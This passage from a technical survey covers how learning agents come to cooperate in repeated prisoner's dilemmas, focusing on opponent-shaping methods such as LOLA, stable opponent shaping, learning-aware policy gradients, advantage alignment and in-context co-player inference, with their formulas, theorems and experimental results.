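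Learning followed a course similar to the one in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Most players moved towards defection, but some stayed close to tit-for-tat. Once defection was widespread, these players gained by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving, which gave their partners a reason to cooperate. Players ended up reciprocating cooperation and forgiving some defections. Earlier simulations by Nowak and Sigmund had followed a similar path, but players in those simulations copied successful strategies instead of improving their own.

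The initial strategies had to be varied, because changing partners can't help if everyone starts by always defecting. McAvoy and colleagues mostly used a distribution that favours probabilities near 0 and 1. Under it, about 18 players in 10,000 start within 0.1 of tit-for-tat in all four memory-one probabilities, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the probabilities are drawn uniformly. The population took about 100,000 steps to approach full cooperation with the first distribution and about a million with the uniform one.

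Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the cooperation in this earlier model to brief, random encounters. Their tests partly support this, since adding random noise to each update also led a population with equal learning rates to something close to generous tit-for-tat. But randomness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the calculation for an infinite population depends only on the average push from all partners and still produced cooperation. The two models also differ in payoffs, initial strategies and step sizes.

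Changing partners helps in some games but not others. McAvoy and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma with T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, where players who take turns defecting earn an average of 4. Fixed pairs mostly defected, while players in a large mixed population learned to take turns. In another game, two players do best if one follows their own preference and earns 3 while the other gives way and earns 2. Fixed pairs soon settled who would give way, but players who kept changing partners struggled to coordinate. In some prisoner's dilemmas with T + S below 2P, neither arrangement reliably led to the best outcome.

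### How much the learners need to know

Both population models give learners exact gradients. Each step of Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation uses the results of 6.25 million pairings of strategies, each in an infinitely long game. A real learner would have to estimate its gradient from a limited number of games with some of the others. Wolfe and Plotkin say the effect of sampling opponents is unknown, although their results with added noise suggest that a population can still learn to cooperate when updates are imprecise. Noise did little for isolated pairs, 98.9% of which ended up cooperating less than 5% of the time. McAvoy and colleagues also had players try random changes to their strategies instead of following gradients. Their population still learned to cooperate, but the players could compare the payoffs of their old and new strategies exactly.

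The restriction to reactive strategies excludes grim trigger and Pavlov, which depend on a player's own last action as well as the partner's. It also excludes many extortionate strategies, which Wolfe and Plotkin note might change what happens after forgiveness collapses. The simulations by McAvoy and colleagues allow all memory-one strategies, so cooperation doesn't depend on this restriction when partners meet at random, but there is no corresponding theorem.

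In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, everyone also plays everyone else equally often, so a few reciprocators can influence the whole population. Pricing programs in a market with two or three sellers are more like the fixed pairs, or like the populations of ten, which had mixed results. In both models, a learner treats its partners' strategies as fixed when it calculates its gradient, so it doesn't anticipate how its own change will affect what they learn next.

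## Learners that take the partner's learning into account

In opponent shaping, a learner predicts how its partner will update in response to the learner's strategy, and chooses its own update to steer that response. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner, meaning an ordinary gradient learner that doesn't shape others.

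### The extra term in LOLA

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the partner's next step. That step is Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the partner's assumed step size. If the step is small, the new objective is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂V₂/∂θ₂).

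Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁ while holding ∂V₁/∂θ₂ constant, so the learner moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the product of two factors, how much the learner gains when the partner changes and how strongly the learner can affect the partner's incentive to change. If the partner has several parameters, the learner adds up these products over all of them.

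The prisoner's dilemma shows why the second term favours reciprocity. Suppose the learner plays a reactive strategy (p after cooperation, q after defection) against a partner that has no memory and cooperates with probability y in every round. Without discounting, the partner's average payoff rises with y at the rate

(4 − 2y)p − (5 − 2y)q − 1.

A higher p strengthens the partner's incentive to cooperate, and a higher q weakens it. The table gives the learner's update when p, q and y are all 1/2 and η is 0.1. At these values, the learner gains 3.5 per unit increase in y.

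| | For p | For q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Effect on the partner's incentive | 3 | −4 |
| Shaping term | 1.05 | −1.40 |
| Total | 0.30 | −2.15 |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities, because a partner without memory never rewards it for cooperating. The LOLA learner raises p and lowers q, moving towards tit-for-tat. At the start, the partner's incentive to cooperate is −1.5, so it would learn to defect, but against tit-for-tat the incentive is +2. The LOLA learner raises p only if η, the step size it assumes, is above about 0.07. The outcome also depends on how the players encode their strategies as parameters, a problem that *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses.

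### The first experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of memory-one learners with γ = 0.96 and payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. They ran each pairing 50 times, with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from play.

| Both learners | Rate of tit-for-tat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
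| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The measure of tit-for-tat seems loose. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really cooperated, their average payoff would have been about −1.8. The payoffs, which are clearer evidence, show that most LOLA pairs cooperated. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's parameters from its actions.

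They also paired different algorithms, including a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its partner uses LOLA.

| Algorithm | Payoff against a naive learner | Payoff against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

If designers could choose only among these three, two LOLA learners would be in a learning equilibrium. This result comes from experiments on one game. Foerster and colleagues do not prove a similar result for gradient-based rules in general, and they leave open whether a learner that searches more widely could exploit LOLA.

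### Stable opponent shaping

LOLA is not guaranteed to converge, and two LOLA learners can do worse than two naive ones. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows the latter with two cyclists who face opposite ways on a tandem. They pedal with forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. LOLA learners each pedal harder because they expect the other to give way, and with a step size of 0.1 they settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9.

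Their remedy, stable opponent shaping, multiplies LOLA's shaping term by a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm reduces the weight when the shaping term would make the update point against LookAhead's, a variant that anticipates the partner's step without trying to influence it. It also makes the weight very small when the players' combined gradient is shorter than a threshold b, as happens close to a fixed point.

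A fixed point is a set of parameters at which every player's own gradient is zero. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of the players' loss gradients with respect to all the parameters. A fixed point is stable if H is positive semidefinite there, and a strict saddle if H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. The theorems assume that the algorithm uses exact gradients, that the losses are three times continuously differentiable, that H is invertible at stable fixed points, and that the step size is small enough. Letcher and colleagues prove three results under these assumptions.

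- Every stable fixed point has a neighbourhood from which the algorithm converges to it.
- If the algorithm converges, its limit is a fixed point of the game.
- Every strict saddle has a neighbourhood in which a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of leading to the saddle.

None of these depends on how much the players earn at the fixed point. Suppose two players without memory play the prisoner's dilemma, and each gets a bonus equal to half the entropy of its action, a common way to encourage exploration by rewarding unpredictability. At the only fixed point, each cooperates about 10% of the time and earns about 1.3 per round before the bonus. This point is stable, so the theorem guarantees that players who start near it converge to defecting about 90% of the time.

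Players with a memory have better options, but the theorem doesn't show that they learn these rather than worse ones. If the players encode probabilities on an unbounded scale, as is usual, probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at infinity. Always defecting and tit-for-tat both use such probabilities, so strictly speaking the theorem covers neither. In their experiments, Letcher and colleagues keep b "intentionally small to avoid poor SFP", meaning stable fixed points with bad payoffs. In 300 runs, their algorithm mostly learned tit-for-tat, as LOLA did, while LookAhead and naive learners mostly defected. The evidence for cooperation is therefore experimental here too.

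The guarantee is also only local. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no reasonable algorithm can have a global guarantee across all such games. "Reasonable" means that the algorithm stops only at fixed points and almost never converges to a strict maximum of every player's loss. Letcher constructs a two-player game whose only fixed point is such a maximum, so a reasonable algorithm must cycle or diverge. In another game, LOLA and stable opponent shaping provably cycle when their steps are small. Whether this happens in games of practical interest is an open question.

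### Exploiting naive learners, and what happens when both sides shape

In the prisoner's dilemma example above, the LOLA learner moves past tit-for-tat and begins to defect on its cooperating partner. Once the partner always cooperates, the ordinary gradient for p is −2, and at η = 0.1 the shaping term is too small to offset it. If q is 0, the partner still gains by cooperating as long as p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2, the learner averages 4 per round and its partner 1.5.

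This is extortion, a serious objection to using shaping to reach fair cooperation. The victim may still be better off than it would be with a partner like itself. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, a naive learner earned −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another naive learner. If it had also used LOLA, it would have earned −1.04.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, study exploitation and cooperation together. Their agent maximises its total payoff over a long series of repeated games, while its naive partners update between games. Because the partners' learning rules are fixed, they become part of the environment, and the agent faces a single-player problem. The paper's theorem gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of this total payoff. Unlike LOLA, this method needs neither the partners' parameters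 nor second derivatives.

The formula accounts for partners that learn from a batch of B games. One action has only about 1/B of the influence on the partner's update, but that update affects all B games in the next batch. An earlier shaping method, M-FOS, gives the current game B times too much weight and so learns little about shaping. The theorem covers only naive partners and doesn't show that learning converges or leads to cooperation.

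The results on cooperation come from experiments with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting and −1 for being exploited. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they began by always defecting. Two such agents then became cooperative when trained against each other. In these calculations each agent kept the same memory-one strategy throughout a series, so this second stage was ordinary gradient learning that started from extortion. An extortioner rewards its partner for cooperating more, so each agent's gradient pointed towards cooperation.

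Learning-aware agents trained in a group that also included naive learners cooperated with each other. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could observe a naive partner learning. A numerical check showed that mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group, since an agent gains by sometimes cooperating after rounds in which only its partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium there either, because a slightly different strategy trains naive learners faster. Agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

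Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain LOLA. When LOLA looks a few steps ahead, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is another shaper, and the pair cooperates. With 20 steps, it has moved too far from the real one, so both agents learn to extort and get low payoffs when they meet. Adding the ordinary gradient improved the result. *COLA* (2022) identifies a related flaw in LOLA, whose prediction is wrong whenever the partner isn't a naive learner.

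The group results also held for neural networks when three-quarters of the partners were naive, whereas agents trained with M-FOS defected. In CleanUp-lite, the new agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a simple rule based on advantages. A player's advantage in a round is how much better the actions taken were for that player than its expected payoff from that state. They assume that each player tries to maximise its own payoff, and that the partner chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. After some approximations, the learner weights its action in round t by

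A₁(t) + βγ [ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] A₂(t),

where A₁ and A₂ are the learner's and the partner's advantages and β sets the strength of shaping. The first term is the usual policy gradient weight. The sign of the second depends on how the learner has fared so far and on how the current round affects the partner.

| Learner's past advantages | Partner's current advantage | Shaping makes the learner's action |
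|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | more likely |
| Positive | Negative | less likely |
| Negative | Positive | less likely |
| Negative | Negative | more likely |

After good experiences, the learner repeats actions that help its partner, and after bad ones it repeats actions that hurt the partner. This requires estimating the partner's advantages, so the learner must see the partner's rewards.

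Duque and colleagues prove three theorems. The first shows that LOLA's update also contains a product of the two players' advantages, if the gradients of the partner's log-probabilities form an orthonormal basis. The second shows that the shaping term in *LOQA* (2024), which works through the partner's estimated action values, is the same apart from a factor that depends on the partner's action probabilities. The third shows that the extra term contributes nothing to the gradient at a Nash equilibrium, so the method preserves every equilibrium, including mutual defection. When both players always defect, no round turns out better or worse than expected, so every advantage is zero and the shaping term gives neither player a reason to change.

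The evidence for reciprocity is again experimental. In games of 16 rounds with γ = 0.9, agents that could remember the whole game learned a strategy that, averaged over ten runs, was close to tit-for-tat. In a seven-player game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply, the best of ten trained agents had a normalised score of 1.63, while no baseline scored above 0.94.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version for more than two players, which adds one product of advantages for each of the other players. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also uses language models, but in the older, asymmetric setup, where a shaper updates only after observing several updates by a naive learner.

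### Inferring the partner during play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, train neural-network agents that read the whole history of a 100-round game, without separating them into naive and learning-aware agents. Each agent plays half its games against another such agent and half against random memory-one strategies. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must work out the best reply as the game goes on.

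This adaptation has the same role as naive learning, but it happens within a single game and doesn't change the network. It also makes the agent exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, both moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier work.

Weis and colleagues found that agents trained with the full mixture of partners learned to cooperate under both training methods they tried. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against each other, or if they were told who they were facing and so didn't need to adapt. Extortioners learned to cooperate with each other less reliably under a standard policy-gradient method, where some pairs began to cooperate and later returned to defection.

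The paper's theorems concern the other method, in which each agent learns to predict the whole interaction, including its own actions. The agent then multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value. Weis and colleagues prove that a local predictive equilibrium exists if the set of possible parameters is closed, bounded and convex and the gradient of the prediction error is continuous. In this equilibrium, no small change to an agent's parameters improves its predictions to first order, given how everyone currently behaves. Under similar conditions, if agents can randomise over models, there is also an equilibrium in which no agent could predict better by choosing different models.

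Another theorem shows that if the predictions are perfect, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent plays a best reply to its own model, which must be right about events that occur in play but can be wrong about others. Two agents that always defect, and predict this with certainty, meet the condition for perfect prediction. Each gives cooperation a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor. Two agents that always cooperate, and predict this with certainty, also meet the condition, even if neither would actually punish a defection.

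Liu and colleagues' regret measure, Repeated Policy Regret, draws on opponent shaping. They prove that if every player keeps this regret low, play converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the undiscounted repeated game. That equilibrium can still be permanent mutual defection.
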